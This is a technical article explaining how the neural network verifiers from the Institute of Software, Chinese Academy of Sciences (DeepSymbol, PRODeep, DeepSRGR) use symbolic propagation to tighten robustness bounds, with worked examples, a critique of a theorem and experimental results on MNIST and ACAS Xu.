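# Symbolic propagation and spurious-region refinement: the neural network verifiers of the Institute of Software, Chinese Academy of Sciences

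## What does a neural network verifier prove, and why can it fail on a robust network?

Neural network verification means trying to prove that a trained network satisfies a specification on every input in a given set, whereas testing covers only the inputs someone tries. Much of its urgency comes from the discovery in the early 2010s that a change to an image too small for a person to notice can make an accurate classifier mislabel it. Attack algorithms search for such altered inputs, called adversarial examples, often by following the network's gradients. Finding one proves that the network violates the specification. Verifiers are for cases where attacks fail, since a heuristic search may have missed an adversarial example.

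Between 2019 and 2021, a group around Lijun Zhang at the Institute of Software, Chinese Academy of Sciences, in Beijing, built three tools of this kind. In *Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2019), including researchers in Changsha, Liverpool and Guangzhou, described a tool that carries linear expressions through a network during the analysis. Yang, Li and colleagues named it DeepSymbol in the 2021 journal version, *Enhancing Robustness Verification for Deep Neural Networks via Symbolic Propagation*. PRODeep, which the group demonstrated in 2020, is a platform that runs several kinds of verifier. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), with further partners in Hangzhou and Singapore, presented DeepSRGR in *Improving Neural Network Verification through Spurious Region Guided Refinement*. DeepSRGR tries to complete proofs that DeepPoly, a verifier from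 ETH Zurich, could not. Its method resembles counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR), a program verification technique that uses a failed proof to find where the analysis was too coarse.

### The property

A feedforward network is a function f that turns a vector of m numbers into a vector of n numbers, one layer at a time. In the networks discussed here, a typical layer has two steps. The first is an affine map, y = Wx + b, which multiplies the incoming vector x by a weight matrix W and adds a constant vector b. The second applies the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(x, 0), to each entry, which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves the others unchanged. In a classifier, the n outputs are scores, one per class, and the network's answer is the class with the largest score. Convolutional layers can be treated the same way, since they are affine steps with many zero or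 shared weights.

A verification problem consists of a network f, a set X of inputs and a set P of acceptable outputs. The task is to determine whether f(X), the set of all outputs that f produces on X, lies inside P.

Local robustness is one instance of that problem. For an input x with class c and a radius r, X is the L-infinity ball around x, which contains every input that differs from x by at most r in each coordinate. For a 28 × 28 greyscale digit with pixel values between 0 and 1 and r = 0.1, the ball contains every image obtained by changing each of the 784 pixels independently by up to 0.1. P is the set of score vectors in which c has the highest score. A verifier therefore has to show that y_c − y_t is positive throughout the ball for every other class t, which means nine inequalities for ten digits.

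The L-infinity ball is a practical choice because it is a box, with one interval per coordinate, which the verifiers discussed below can represent exactly. They can't represent a Euclidean ball exactly because its surface is curved. Yang and colleagues add in the journal paper that a vector's L-infinity norm never exceeds its other L_p norms, so robustness on the L-infinity ball implies robustness on the Euclidean ball of the same radius.

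Such a proof covers only one input and its neighbourhood, and it does not show whether the original class was correct. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) also define a global version that covers all inputs at once. To check it, they had to encode two copies of the network side by side, which they managed only for small networks.

### Exact solvers and what they cost

A verifier is sound if every property it reports as verified holds. It is complete if, given enough time, it settles every case. An incomplete verifier may return "unknown" even when the property holds.

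The direct way to get both is to search exhaustively for a counterexample. A solver is given the equations of the network, the constraints that define X, and the negation of P. If these have a solution, it is an input on which the network violates P. If they have none, P holds. If the network were purely affine, this would be a linear program (minimising or maximising a linear expression under linear constraints), which solvers handle well even when it is large, but the ReLU steps make the problem nonlinear.

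The difficulty of verification depends on the range of values that reaches each neuron. Suppose a neuron's input before the ReLU lies between l and u. If l ≥ 0, the neuron is definitely activated and its output equals its input. If u ≤ 0, it is definitely deactivated and its output is 0. Both cases are linear. If l < 0 < u, the neuron is uncertain, and the solver has to consider two cases: the input is at least 0 and the output equals it, or the input is at most 0 and the output is 0. Within each combination of cases the whole network is affine, so a single linear program is enough to decide the question, but n uncertain neurons can produce up to 2^n combinations. Katz and colleagues proved the problem NP-complete by showing how to turn any instance of 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in logic, into a small ReLU network with a matching property. Under the usual assumptions of complexity theory,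 no algorithm can avoid the exponential worst case.

Clever algorithms do help on particular networks. Reluplex, the solver that Katz and colleagues built, extends the simplex algorithm, the standard procedure for linear programs. It represents each ReLU as a pair of variables, one for the input and one for the output, and temporarily allows their values to violate the ReLU function. It first repairs violated bounds, then the mismatched pairs one by one. It splits a neuron into its two cases only after repairing the same pair five times. Katz and colleagues tested it on ACAS Xu, a prototype collision-avoidance system for drones consisting of 45 small networks, each with five inputs and 300 ReLU neurons. The maximum depth of nested splits, averaged over the networks for each property, ranged from 21 to 69, far below 300. After splits on about a tenth of the neurons, tighter bounds often determined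 which case applied to each of the rest.

Proof time still rises steeply with the radius. At one of the five points where Katz and colleagues tested local robustness, the proof took 6 seconds for a radius of 0.01 and 14,560 seconds, about four hours, for a radius of 0.1. That network had five inputs, whereas one that classifies images has hundreds or thousands.

Planet, the other early solver of this type, uses a satisfiability solver, a program that searches for true/false assignments (Ehlers, 2017, *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*). The satisfiability solver picks which side of zero neurons fall on, and a linear program checks whether those choices are possible in an approximation of the network. If they aren't, Planet discards every assignment that includes them. Ehlers tried Planet on a digit classifier with 1,341 nodes, including 48 max-pooling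 nodes with 16 inputs each and 18 ReLU neurons, which give 2^210 combinations (the paper prints 2^162). In under two minutes, Planet showed that no change of up to 8% per pixel, with the border pixels fixed, would make the network classify a certain 3 as a 4. At 12%, it ran for four hours without an answer. These results cover one image and one wrong class.

*A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2017) showed that both solvers are forms of branch and bound. They split the problem, compute a bound on each piece, and discard the pieces whose bound rules out a counterexample. Tighter bounds leave less splitting to do. Recent successors to this approach include *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), a framework for convolutional networks.

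Reluplex and Planet are exact as algorithms, meaning sound and complete, but their implementations are not guaranteed to be. Both tools rely on linear-programming software that uses floating-point numbers, and rounding can make such software declare a solvable system unsolvable. Katz and colleagues measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and reset the calculation when it grew too large, but they conceded that this does not guarantee soundness. Li and colleagues raise the same problem and cite another team's report of wrong results from Reluplex.

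### Computing with sets

Abstract interpretation gives up completeness to gain speed. Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced it in 1977 for analysing ordinary programs, which also have too many possible runs to check one at a time. They proposed running the program once on a simple set that contains all the possible values. In 2018 the tool AI² applied the idea to neural networks, treating each layer as a program statement.

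The procedure goes as follows.

1. Choose an abstract domain, a family of simple sets such as boxes. A member of the family is an abstract element, which the computer stores as a short list of numbers or inequalities. The concretization γ(a) of an element a is the actual set of points that the list describes.
2. Pick an element a₀ whose concretization contains all of X.
3. For each layer, apply an abstract transformer, a rule that turns one abstract element into the next. The transformer is sound if the new element contains every output that the real layer f could produce from the old one. In symbols, f(γ(a)) ⊆ γ(f#(a)), where f# is the transformer.
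4. After the last layer, check whether the final concretization lies inside P.

The whole analysis is sound by induction. If the element before a layer contains all the real values, so does the element after it, and the final set therefore contains f(X). If the final set lies inside P, f(X) does too. But the final set usually also contains points that no input produces, and if some of these fall outside P, the check fails even if the network is robust. At that stage the analysis cannot tell a real violation from an artefact, so the result is "unknown".

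The relevant classical domains are boxes, zonotopes and polyhedra. A box gives only an interval for each variable. A zonotope writes each variable as a constant plus a weighted sum of noise symbols ε₁, ε₂, …, each ranging over an interval. Because variables can share symbols, a zonotope can capture some of the dependencies between them. Its shape is always symmetric about a centre. Polyhedra allow any set of linear inequalities.

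Li and colleagues compare the three on a small example. The input set has four points, (1, 0), (0, 2), (1, 2) and (2, 1). One layer computes y₁ = x₁ + 2x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂ + 1, then applies ReLU to both. The true outputs are (1, 2), (4, 0), (5, 0) and (4, 2). The areas in the table follow by geometry from the sets that Li and colleagues give.

| Domain | Set around the four inputs | Ranges before ReLU | Set after ReLU |
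|---|---|---|---|
| Box | square [0, 2] × [0, 2], area 4 | y₁ in [0, 6], y₂ in [−1, 3] | [0, 6] × [0, 3], area 18 |
| Zonotope | hexagon, area 3 | y₁ in [1, 5], y₂ in [−1, 3] | [1, 5] × [0, 3], area 12 |
| Polyhedra | quadrilateral with the four points as corners, area 2 | y₁ in [1, 5], y₂ in [−1, 2] | quadrilateral with corners (1, 2), (4, 2), (5, 0), (3, 0), area 5 |

Suppose the property is that the second output never exceeds 2.5. It holds, since the largest true value is 2. Polyhedra prove it, but the box and the zonotope both fail because the square and the hexagon contain the point (2, 0), which is not among the four inputs and gives y₂ = 3.

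Polyhedra are precise, but at an uncertain neuron the analysis has to cut the polyhedron in two, flatten the negative part to zero and then find one polyhedron that encloses both pieces. In the worst case, the time and memory needed grow exponentially, and Li and colleagues regard the domain as impractical for large networks. Most later work, including theirs, aims for nearly the same precision with time and memory requirements closer to those of boxes.

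### Where the slack comes from

Some of the slack in the table comes from the first step, because a square fits four scattered points poorly. Local robustness avoids this loss, since the L-infinity ball is itself a box, but two other sources of slack remain.

One reason is that the analysis ignores how neurons depend on each other. Li and colleagues illustrate this with two inputs x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and three affine steps: y₁ = x₁ + x₂, y₂ = x₁ − x₂ and z = y₁ + y₂. Boxes give y₁ the range [0, 2] and y₂ the range [−1, 1], and adding these intervals gives z the range [−1, 3]. But z equals 2x₁, so its true range is [0, 2]. For z to be −1, y₁ would have to be 0 and y₂ would have to be −1, but the first requires x₂ = 0 and the second requires x₂ = 1. Adding the intervals does not account for both neurons depending on the same x₂.

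This is enough to make a proof fail. If a classifier gives its first class the score z + 0.5 and its second class a constant 0, the first class wins everywhere on the square by at least 0.5. But the box analysis puts the lower bound of the margin at −0.5 and returns "unknown". A zonotope would give a tighter bound here because x₂ has its own noise symbol, which enters y₁ and y₂ with opposite signs and cancels in the sum.

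Uncertain neurons are the other source, and they affect even domains that handle affine steps without loss. The graph of ReLU between l and u bends at 0, so no single linear equation describes it. The zonotope in the table replaces the uncertain y₂ with a fresh symbol ranging over [0, 3], which loses any link between y₂ and y₁. Ehlers uses a finer approximation with three inequalities for a neuron with input x and output d. These are d ≥ 0, d ≥ x and d ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l), and together they enclose the graph in a triangle. This is the tightest convex set that contains the graph of one ReLU taken alone, but it still includes false values. With l = −1 and u = 3, it allows outputs up to 0.75 when the input is 0 and the true output is 0.

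The triangle has area −l·u/2, so it shrinks as either bound moves towards 0 and vanishes when one reaches 0. Yang and colleagues note in the refinement paper that, for ReLU networks under DeepPoly, over-approximation arises only at uncertain neurons. They therefore advise computing the bounds of those neurons as precisely as possible and showing that as many of them as possible are not in fact uncertain.

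The two sources of imprecision also make each other worse. Suppose z from the example above is the input to a ReLU. Its true range is [0, 2], so the neuron is definitely activated and the ReLU changes nothing. With the box range of [−1, 3], the neuron counts as uncertain, and the analysis uses a triangle approximation that adds false values to a range that was already too wide. The wider ranges carry into the next layer, where more neurons have input ranges that straddle zero. Keeping the expression 2x₁ would have avoided both losses of precision.

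## How does symbolic propagation tighten the bounds?

Symbolic propagation writes each neuron as a linear expression in earlier variables and computes a range only after simplifying that expression. In the last example, z = y₁ + y₂ simplifies to 2x₁, which gives the true range, [0, 2], instead of [−1, 3].

Interval arithmetic is exact on a linear expression if each variable occurs once and the variables range independently. For example, 3a − 2b is smallest when a is smallest and b is largest, which can happen together because a and b are independent. Collecting terms ensures that each variable occurs only once. The range computed from a box of inputs therefore stays exact through any number of affine steps, and only nonlinear steps can make it inexact.

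### Earlier versions of the idea

Program analysts simplified expressions this way well before anyone applied the technique to neural networks. In *Symbolic Methods to Enhance the Precision of Numerical Abstract Domains* (first presented at a conference in January 2006), Miné (2007) rewrites a program's arithmetic before passing it to the abstract domain. One of his examples is the assignment Y ← 3X − X, with X between a and b. Plain interval arithmetic gives Y the range [3a − b, 3b − a], while the simplified form 2X gives [2a, 2b]. For a = 0 and b = 1, these are [−1, 3] and [0, 2], the same two answers as above.

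Miné calls this kind of rewriting linearization. He combines it with symbolic constant propagation, which stores the expression last assigned to a variable and substitutes it wherever the variable occurs later. His example program computes an absolute value. It reads X from [−10, 20], copies X into Y, and replaces Y by −X if Y ≤ 0. An interval analysis narrows Y to [−10, 0] at the test but leaves X at [−10, 20], so −X lies in [−20, 10] and the final range of Y is [−20, 20]. With X substituted for Y, the test becomes X ≤ 0. This narrows X to [−10, 0], so −X lies in [0, 10] and the final range of Y is [0, 20], which is exact.

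The rewriting does not depend on the domain. Miné proves that an analysis may replace an expression e with another expression e′ whenever e′ can take every value that e takes in the situations the current abstract element describes. He shows how to add both techniques to intervals, to polyhedra and to octagons, which bound sums and differences of pairs of variables. His doctoral thesis, *Weakly Relational Numerical Abstract Domains*, had already presented them as generic additions to any numerical domain. He built them into Astrée, an analyser that helped prove that the flight-control software of the Airbus A340 and A380 had no run-time errors.

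For neural networks, the direct ancestor is ReluVal, a verifier from Columbia University. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) illustrates it with a toy network for steering a drone. The inputs are a distance x in [4, 6] and an angle y in [1, 5], and the output must not exceed 20. Two hidden neurons compute 2x + 3y and x + y, and the output is their difference. Plain intervals give the hidden neurons [11, 27] and [5, 11] and the output [0, 22], which is too wide to prove the property. Since both neurons are always positive, ReluVal can keep their expressions and subtract them to get x + 2y, which has the range [6, 16].

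ReluVal stores two linear equations for each neuron, one for a lower and one for an upper bound. To form a neuron's lower equation, it multiplies positive weights by the previous layer's lower equations and negative weights by the upper ones. For the upper equation it does the reverse. A definitely activated neuron keeps both equations, and a definitely deactivated one gets 0 for both. At an uncertain neuron, ReluVal sets the lower equation to 0 and usually replaces the upper one with a constant equal to its largest value, a step Wang and colleagues call concretization. It can keep the upper equation only where that equation never goes negative. For example, an upper equation of x − y would equal −1 at x = 4 and y = 5, which is below the neuron's true output of 0 and so is not an upper bound.

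On the networks that Wang and colleagues tested, symbolic intervals cut the error in the output ranges by 85.67% compared with plain intervals. ReluVal removes more of the error by splitting the input region and analysing the parts separately. In the drone example, halving the range of y narrows the plain-interval result to [2, 20].

Li and colleagues say that they extend ReluVal's technique, and they present as their advance that their version works on top of any abstract domain. Miné's paper on symbolic methods is the closer precedent for this, but they don't cite it. The only work of his in their bibliography is *Tutorial on Static Inference of Numeric Invariants by Abstract Interpretation* (Miné, 2017), which they cite as a general reference on abstract domains and soundness. Their own contribution is to fit such a symbolic method to the layers of a network and work out how much precision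 it gives there.

In an early preprint, Li and colleagues also claimed that ReluVal's propagation is unsound. The section they refer readers to discusses floating-point errors in Reluplex, Planet and Sherlock but never mentions ReluVal. In the published paper, they dropped the claim and said only that ReluVal's method is specific to intervals. Wang and colleagues had guarded against rounding errors by making ReluVal round every lower bound down and every upper bound up. They did this because numbers as small as 0.00000001 can round to 0, and a later weight of 1,000 then multiplies the error.

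### The state of the analysis

To work with any domain, DeepSymbol keeps the expressions beside the abstract element, in a state with four parts:

- n#, an element of the chosen numeric domain, such as a box or a zonotope;
- C, the set of free variables, which have no expression of their own;
- S, the set of constrained variables, each equal to a known linear expression;
- ξ, a map that assigns to every variable in S its expression, written in free variables only.

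At the start, every input is free, and S and ξ are empty. For an assignment y := w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b, the analysis first replaces each constrained variable on the right-hand side with its expression from ξ and collects the terms. It then adds y to S and stores the simplified expression in ξ. Finally, it passes this expression, instead of the original one, to the numeric domain's assignment rule. Because the stored expressions contain only free variables, one round of substitution is enough, however deep the layer. If the right-hand side is a constant, y becomes a free variable, and the numeric domain stores its value.

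In the opening example, after two steps, C contains x₁ and x₂, S contains y₁ and y₂, and ξ contains the expressions for y₁ and y₂. For z = y₁ + y₂, the analysis substitutes these expressions, gets 2x₁, and passes the assignment z := 2x₁ to the box domain. The box domain evaluates it as before and returns [0, 2].

The rewriting is sound in exact arithmetic because substituting one affine map into another gives their exact composition, which is the argument Li and colleagues make. In their discussion, they criticise floating-point solvers in other tools but don't explain how DeepSymbol rounds the coefficients it multiplies and adds.

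The expressions take more memory than a plain box, which needs two numbers per neuron. Each expression can have one coefficient for every free variable. For a 28 × 28 image, that means 784 for the inputs and one more for each uncertain neuron in earlier layers. The size of an expression grows in proportion to the number of variables, whereas polyhedra can grow exponentially. AI² instead gains precision by keeping several abstract elements at once, and Li and colleagues regard symbolic propagation as the lighter of the two methods.

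Testing a condition such as y ≥ 0 changes only n#, through the numeric domain's rule for tests. A join merges two states from different branches of a computation. It applies the domain's join to the two numeric elements and keeps a variable's expression in ξ only if both branches have the same one. A variable that loses its expression becomes free.

### ReLU neurons

DeepSymbol treats a ReLU like an if-statement in a program. It assigns the affine sum to y, then joins two branches, one where y ≥ 0 and y is unchanged, and one where y < 0 and y becomes 0. The result depends on the range that the numeric domain computed for y.

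If the neuron is definitely activated, only the first branch is possible, and y keeps its linear expression. If it is definitely deactivated, y is 0. If it is uncertain, both branches are possible. Because y has a linear expression in one and is 0 in the other, the join discards the expression. The neuron's output becomes a fresh free variable s with the range [0, u], where u is the upper bound that the domain computed for the neuron's input.

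Taken literally, the join as Li and colleagues print it would also delete the expression of a definitely activated neuron, because the impossible branch has no expression for y. They make clear in the text that the expression should stay, so an implementation has to discard an impossible branch before joining, as is usual in abstract interpretation.

Symbolic expressions give tighter ranges, which can show that a neuron is definitely activated. The analysis can then keep that neuron's expression and cancel more terms in later steps. Suppose that the next step in the opening example is w = ReLU(z) − ReLU(y₁). Plain intervals leave the sign of z uncertain, so ReLU(z) would become a fresh variable in [0, 3], and w would get the range [−2, 3] even if the analysis kept the expression for y₁. With the expression z = 2x₁, the neuron is definitely activated, so the subtraction gives w = x₁ − x₂,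 with the range [−1, 1].

To pass such gains on, Li and colleagues add the equation between a definitely activated neuron and its expression to the numeric element, using the domain's meet operation, which intersects an element with a condition. A zonotope or polyhedron can represent some or all of that equation. A box can't store an equation between variables, but it can use one to narrow an interval.

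How well symbolic propagation works depends on the size of the region. Li and colleagues expect small perturbations to leave most neurons on one side of zero, so long stretches of the network are affine over the whole region. As the radius grows, more neurons become uncertain, and each of them ends a chain of cancellations. The experiments in the next section support both claims.

### The example with numbers

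Li and colleagues illustrate the method on a network with two inputs, x and y, and two hidden neurons, h₁ = ReLU(2x + 3y) and h₂ = ReLU(x − y). The output is h₁ − h₂.

For x in [4, 6] and y in [3, 4], the input of h₁ lies in [17, 24] and that of h₂ in [0, 3]. Neither input can be negative, so both neurons are definitely activated. Plain intervals give the output the range [17 − 3, 24 − 0] = [14, 24], but the output cannot reach 14 because that would require x = 4 in h₁ and x = 6 in h₂. Symbolic propagation subtracts the expressions to get x + 4y, which has the range [16, 22]. This range is exact because the network is affine on this region.

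If y lies in [4.5, 5] instead, the input of h₁ ranges over [21.5, 27] and the input of h₂ over [−1, 1.5]. h₂ is now uncertain, so DeepSymbol replaces its output with a new variable s in [0, 1.5]. The network's output becomes 2x + 3y − s, which ranges over [20, 27].

Plain intervals give [21.5 − 1.5, 27 − 0], which is also [20, 27], so symbolic propagation gains nothing here. The true range is [21.5, 26], found by treating the two sides of the ReLU separately. Where x ≤ y, the output is 2x + 3y, which has a minimum of 21.5 at x = 4 and y = 4.5. Where x ≥ y, it is x + 4y, which has a maximum of 26 at x = 6 and y = 5. The lower bound of 20 combines x = 4 in h₁ with s = 1.5, a value s takes only at x = 6. Once s is a free variable, nothing in the state links it to x.

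| Range of y | Plain intervals | Symbolic propagation on boxes | True range |
|---|---|---|---|
| [3, 4] | [14, 24] | [16, 22] | [16, 22] |
| [4.5, 5] | [20, 27] | [20, 27] | [21.5, 26] |

The fresh variable can still tighten the bounds in later layers. Suppose the next layer computes p = h₁ + h₂ and q = h₁ − h₂, and the layer after that adds them. Both p and q are positive throughout the region, so DeepSymbol keeps their expressions, 2x + 3y + s and 2x + 3y − s. The s cancels in the sum, which leaves 4x + 6y with the exact range [43, 54]. ReluVal replaces h₂ with the bounds 0 and 1.5 instead of a named variable. This leaves a gap of 1.5 between its lower and upper bounds on p, and the same gap for q. The gaps add up in the sum, giving the wider range [41.5, 55.5].

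ReluVal can be tighter than DeepSymbol because it has separate lower and upper equations for each neuron. In deeper layers, an uncertain neuron's upper equation may be positive over the whole region while its lower equation is not, and ReluVal then keeps the upper one. DeepSymbol has a single expression per neuron and discards it whenever the neuron is uncertain.

### Max pooling

A max-pooling neuron outputs the largest of its inputs. If the lower bound of one input exceeds the upper bounds of all the others, that input is always the largest, and DeepSymbol gives the neuron that input's expression. With inputs in [4, 6] and [1, 3], for example, the first passes through unchanged. Otherwise, as with [4, 6] and [1, 5], the analysis introduces a fresh variable. Its lower bound is the largest of the inputs' lower bounds and its upper bound is the largest of their upper bounds, so its range here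 is [4, 6].

The analysis considers one case for each input, in which that input is at least as large as the rest, and joins all the cases. How much these conditions tighten the bounds depends on the numeric domain. For example, if ε₁ and ε₂ are independent inputs in [−1, 1], then x₁ = 2 + ε₁ + ε₂ and x₂ = 2 + ε₁ − ε₂ both have the range [0, 4]. Their maximum is 2 + ε₁ + |ε₂|, which can't fall below 1. With boxes, the condition x₁ ≥ x₂ compares two identical intervals and rules out nothing, so the result is [0, 4]. A zonotope stores x₁ and x₂ as expressions in the shared symbols, so the condition becomes ε₂ ≥ 0, which raises the lower bound of x₁ to 1. The other case is symmetric, so the result is [1, 4].

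The box gives a looser bound here because DeepSymbol's rule for conditions passes a test to the numeric domain without substituting the stored expressions, which already imply that x₁ − x₂ = 2ε₂. Miné substitutes into tests as well as assignments, which is why his method succeeds on his absolute-value program. If DeepSymbol did the same, the box would narrow ε₂ to [0, 1] in one case and to [−1, 0] in the other, and it would also reach [1, 4].

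### Theorem 3.7

Li and colleagues compare boxes and zonotopes, with and without symbolic propagation, in a theorem with three parts.

1. For a fully connected ReLU network and a box of inputs, boxes with symbolic propagation are more precise than zonotopes without it.
2. For the same networks and inputs, boxes with symbolic propagation and zonotopes with symbolic propagation give the same result.
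3. For some convolutional network and some box of inputs, zonotopes with symbolic propagation are more precise than boxes with it.

The proof of part 1 goes through the network neuron by neuron. It assumes that the box analysis with expressions has been at least as precise as the zonotope analysis so far, which is true at the start because the input region is a box. If the next neuron is uncertain for the box analysis, it is also uncertain for the zonotope analysis, whose range is at least as wide. Both then assign an interval from 0 to their own upper bound, and the box analysis's upper bound is no larger. If the box analysis finds that the neuron is definitely activated or deactivated, it loses no precision. The zonotope analysis either finds the same or treats the neuron as uncertain and loses precision. The assumption therefore still holds after the neuron.

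Part 2 has a similar proof. If the two analyses agree before a neuron, they compute the same range for its input and put the neuron in the same category. If the neuron is uncertain, both introduce the same interval, and otherwise both keep the exact expression. Part 3 follows from the max-pooling example, since ε₁ and ε₂ form a box of inputs and an affine layer can compute x₁ and x₂ from them. Based on the theorem, Li and colleagues recommend boxes with symbolic propagation for fully connected networks, because zonotopes take more time and add no precision.

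"More precise" in part 1 has to mean "at least as precise", because if no neuron is uncertain, the network is affine on the region and both analyses are exact.

A zonotope is also a list of linear expressions in independent symbols. If a zonotope analysis leaves the expressions of definitely activated neurons unchanged and gives each uncertain neuron a fresh symbol ranging over [0, u], it performs the same calculation as DeepSymbol on boxes, and part 1 becomes an equality. The four-point example of the previous section used this kind of analysis. DeepSymbol on boxes can be strictly tighter only when the zonotope analysis loses more precision than this.

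The two versions of the proof give different reasons for this extra loss. In the published one, Li and colleagues say that zonotopes can lose precision even at a definitely activated neuron because of their limited expressiveness. That is hard to reconcile with the fact that zonotopes represent affine steps exactly. They explain the loss better in the preprint, where they say that zonotopes lose nothing on affine steps or at neurons whose sign is certain, but that the join at uncertain neurons destroys relations between variables. The zonotope baselines in the experiments use general-purpose joins from two software libraries, Apron and ELINA, so DeepSymbol's advantage over them probably comes largely from avoiding those joins.

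Symbolic propagation can also lose precision when the inputs do not form a box. Suppose that the inputs lie on the line segment where x₁ = x₂, with both between 0 and 1, and the network computes x₁ − x₂. A zonotope can use the same symbol for both inputs, which gives exactly 0. Boxes with symbolic propagation treat x₁ and x₂ as independent and give [−1, 1]. This problem does not arise for local robustness in the L-infinity norm, because the input region is a box. The region in Li and colleagues' experiments is also a box, since only the brightest pixels may change, and only by getting brighter.

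### The zonotope outside the theorem

The proof of part 1 relies on the fact that the zonotope analysis replaces the output of an uncertain neuron with an interval and drops the link to the neuron's input. In the journal version, Yang and colleagues state that "Zonotope" in the theorem means a particular domain from 2009 and 2010, which Apron implements. Other zonotope analyses don't have to drop the link.

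DeepZ, which Singh, Gehr and colleagues at ETH Zurich published in 2018, keeps an uncertain neuron's output dependent on its input. For an input x in [l, u], it writes the output as λx + η, where λ = u/(u − l) and η is a new symbol ranging over [0, −ul/(u − l)]. This is sound because ReLU(x) − λx is 0 at x = 0 and rises linearly to −ul/(u − l) at both ends of the interval, so every true output is λx plus some η in that range. The λx term lets the output share variables with the other neurons in its layer, and later layers can cancel them.

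In the worked example with y in [4.5, 5], the uncertain neuron has l = −1 and u = 1.5, so λ = 0.6 and η ranges over [0, 0.6]. The output is 2x + 3y − 0.6(x − y) − η = 1.4x + 3.6y − η, which has the range [21.2, 26.4]. DeepSymbol's range was [20, 27], and the true range is [21.5, 26]. A zonotope without symbolic propagation is strictly more precise than DeepSymbol here, and this network is fully connected with a box of inputs, so part 1 of the theorem is false if "zonotope" includes DeepZ. DeepPoly, which also keeps a link to the neuron's input, is more precise than DeepSymbol on this network too.

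The gap can be measured by the area that each method allows in the plane of the neuron's input and output. The triangle from the previous section has area −ul/2. DeepZ's parallelogram has twice that area, −ul. The interval [0, u] allows a rectangle with area u(u − l), which exceeds the parallelogram's area by u². In the example, the three areas are 0.75, 1.5 and 3.75. The excess is greatest for neurons that are almost definitely activated, with u large and l just below 0. For those neurons the ReLU is very nearly the identity, so the expression that DeepSymbol discards is almost exact.

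DeepZ's bounds are sometimes looser than DeepSymbol's because its parallelogram extends below zero. The output of the uncertain neuron has the range [−0.6, 1.5] under DeepZ and [0, 1.5] under DeepSymbol. If a later layer uses that neuron with a positive weight and nothing else depends on the same inputs, no cancellation offsets the lower bound of −0.6, and the plain interval gives the tighter result.

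## How much did symbolic propagation gain in the experiments?

Li and colleagues measured the gain from symbolic propagation on networks that classify handwritten digits and on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. Their main baseline was AI², from ETH Zurich, which Gehr, Mirman and colleagues (2018) presented in *AI2* as the first sound and scalable analyser for deep networks. The original program was not available, so Li and colleagues wrote their own version, AI2-r, which runs on boxes and on the zonotopes from Apron and ELINA. They built DeepSymbol on the same code, so a difference between the two programs on the same domain comes from the symbolic expressions.

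The reference bounds come from Planet. They are usually much tighter, but they may still be wider than the true ranges because Planet computes them from a linear approximation of the network.

Li and colleagues trained nine networks on MNIST, a standard set of 28 × 28 greyscale images of digits. Seven are fully connected and range from 3 × 20 (three hidden layers of 20 neurons) to 9 × 200. The other two are convolutional. CNN1 has 12,412 neurons and two max-pooling layers, and CNN2 has 89,572 neurons and no max pooling. Everything ran on a desktop processor with 16 GB of memory. Each run covered one image and one size of perturbation, and could take up to an hour on a fully connected network and up to eight hours on a convolutional one.

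### The input region

For the MNIST digits, Li and colleagues let pixels only get brighter, instead of using the L-infinity ball. They fixed a tolerance δ, and a pixel whose value was at least 1 − δ could take any value from its original one up to 1. Every other pixel stayed fixed. With δ = 0.6, for example, a pixel at 0.5 can rise as far as 1, and a pixel at 0.3 can't change. The digits are bright strokes on a black background, so only the strokes can get brighter.

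The experiments use tolerances from 0.1 to 0.6, which would be very large as L-infinity radii. The L-infinity ball of radius 0.5 around any image contains the grey image with every pixel at 0.5, so no classifier could be robust on the balls around two digits of different classes. The brightening region avoids this problem. If an image has only pure black and pure white pixels, its region is a single point for every δ below 1. A proof at δ = 0.6 is therefore a much weaker result than one at an L-infinity radius of 0.6.

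### Width of the output ranges

To compare precision, Li and colleagues defined the bound proportion. For each output neuron, they divided the width of the range a method computes by the width plain boxes give, then averaged over the outputs. Plain boxes score 100% by definition, and a smaller proportion means tighter bounds.

The preprint gives an example of the ranges behind the average. For one training image at δ = 0.6, plain boxes bound the 3 × 20 network's score for the digit 7 between −24.63 and 17.80. Zonotopes narrow this range to between −13.10 and 5.53, symbolic propagation to between −6.77 and −0.50, and Planet to between −5.68 and −2.12. These three ranges are 44%, 15% and 8% as wide as the one from plain boxes.

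The largest sample covers 1,000 MNIST images, 100 per digit, on the 3 × 20 network. The table gives the average bound proportions, with Apron's zonotopes in the second column. ELINA's zonotopes were less than one percentage point tighter than Apron's at every tolerance.

| δ | Zonotopes | Symbolic propagation | Planet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.1% | 6.2% | 5.8% |
| 0.2 | 11.1% | 6.9% | 6.1% |
| 0.3 | 18.8% | 8.2% | 6.5% |
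| 0.4 | 30.1% | 10.3% | 7.0% |
| 0.5 | 45.1% | 14.5% | 8.0% |
| 0.6 | 55.7% | 20.0% | 9.0% |
| Average | 28.0% | 11.0% | 7.1% |

Symbolic propagation gains little at δ = 0.1 because very few neurons are uncertain. Its advantage over zonotopes grows with δ, and at 0.5 the zonotope ranges are about three times as wide. The ranges from symbolic propagation are about 5% wider than Planet's at δ = 0.1 and more than twice as wide at 0.6.

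For the other networks, Li and colleagues averaged over the six tolerances and only three images.

| Network | Hidden neurons | Zonotopes | Boxes with symbolic propagation | Planet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 20 | 60 | 28.2% | 9.7% | 7.1% |
| 6 × 20 | 120 | 24.2% | 1.8% | 0.9% |
| 3 × 50 | 150 | 26.7% | 6.9% | 4.5% |
| 3 × 100 | 300 | 28.5% | 5.1% | 2.7% |
| 6 × 100 | 600 | 35.6% | 3.3% | 0.15% |
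| 6 × 200 | 1,200 | 38.7% | 7.1% | 1.9% |
| 9 × 200 | 1,800 | 41.8% | 5.5% | over 1 hour |
| CNN1 | 12,412 | 24.2% | 21.8% | over 8 hours |
| CNN2 | 89,572 | out of memory | 1.1% | over 8 hours |

On the fully connected networks, the averages for symbolic propagation were between a third and a fourteenth of those for zonotopes. When Li and colleagues added symbolic propagation to boxes and both kinds of zonotope, all three gave identical figures, as expected from Theorem 3.7.

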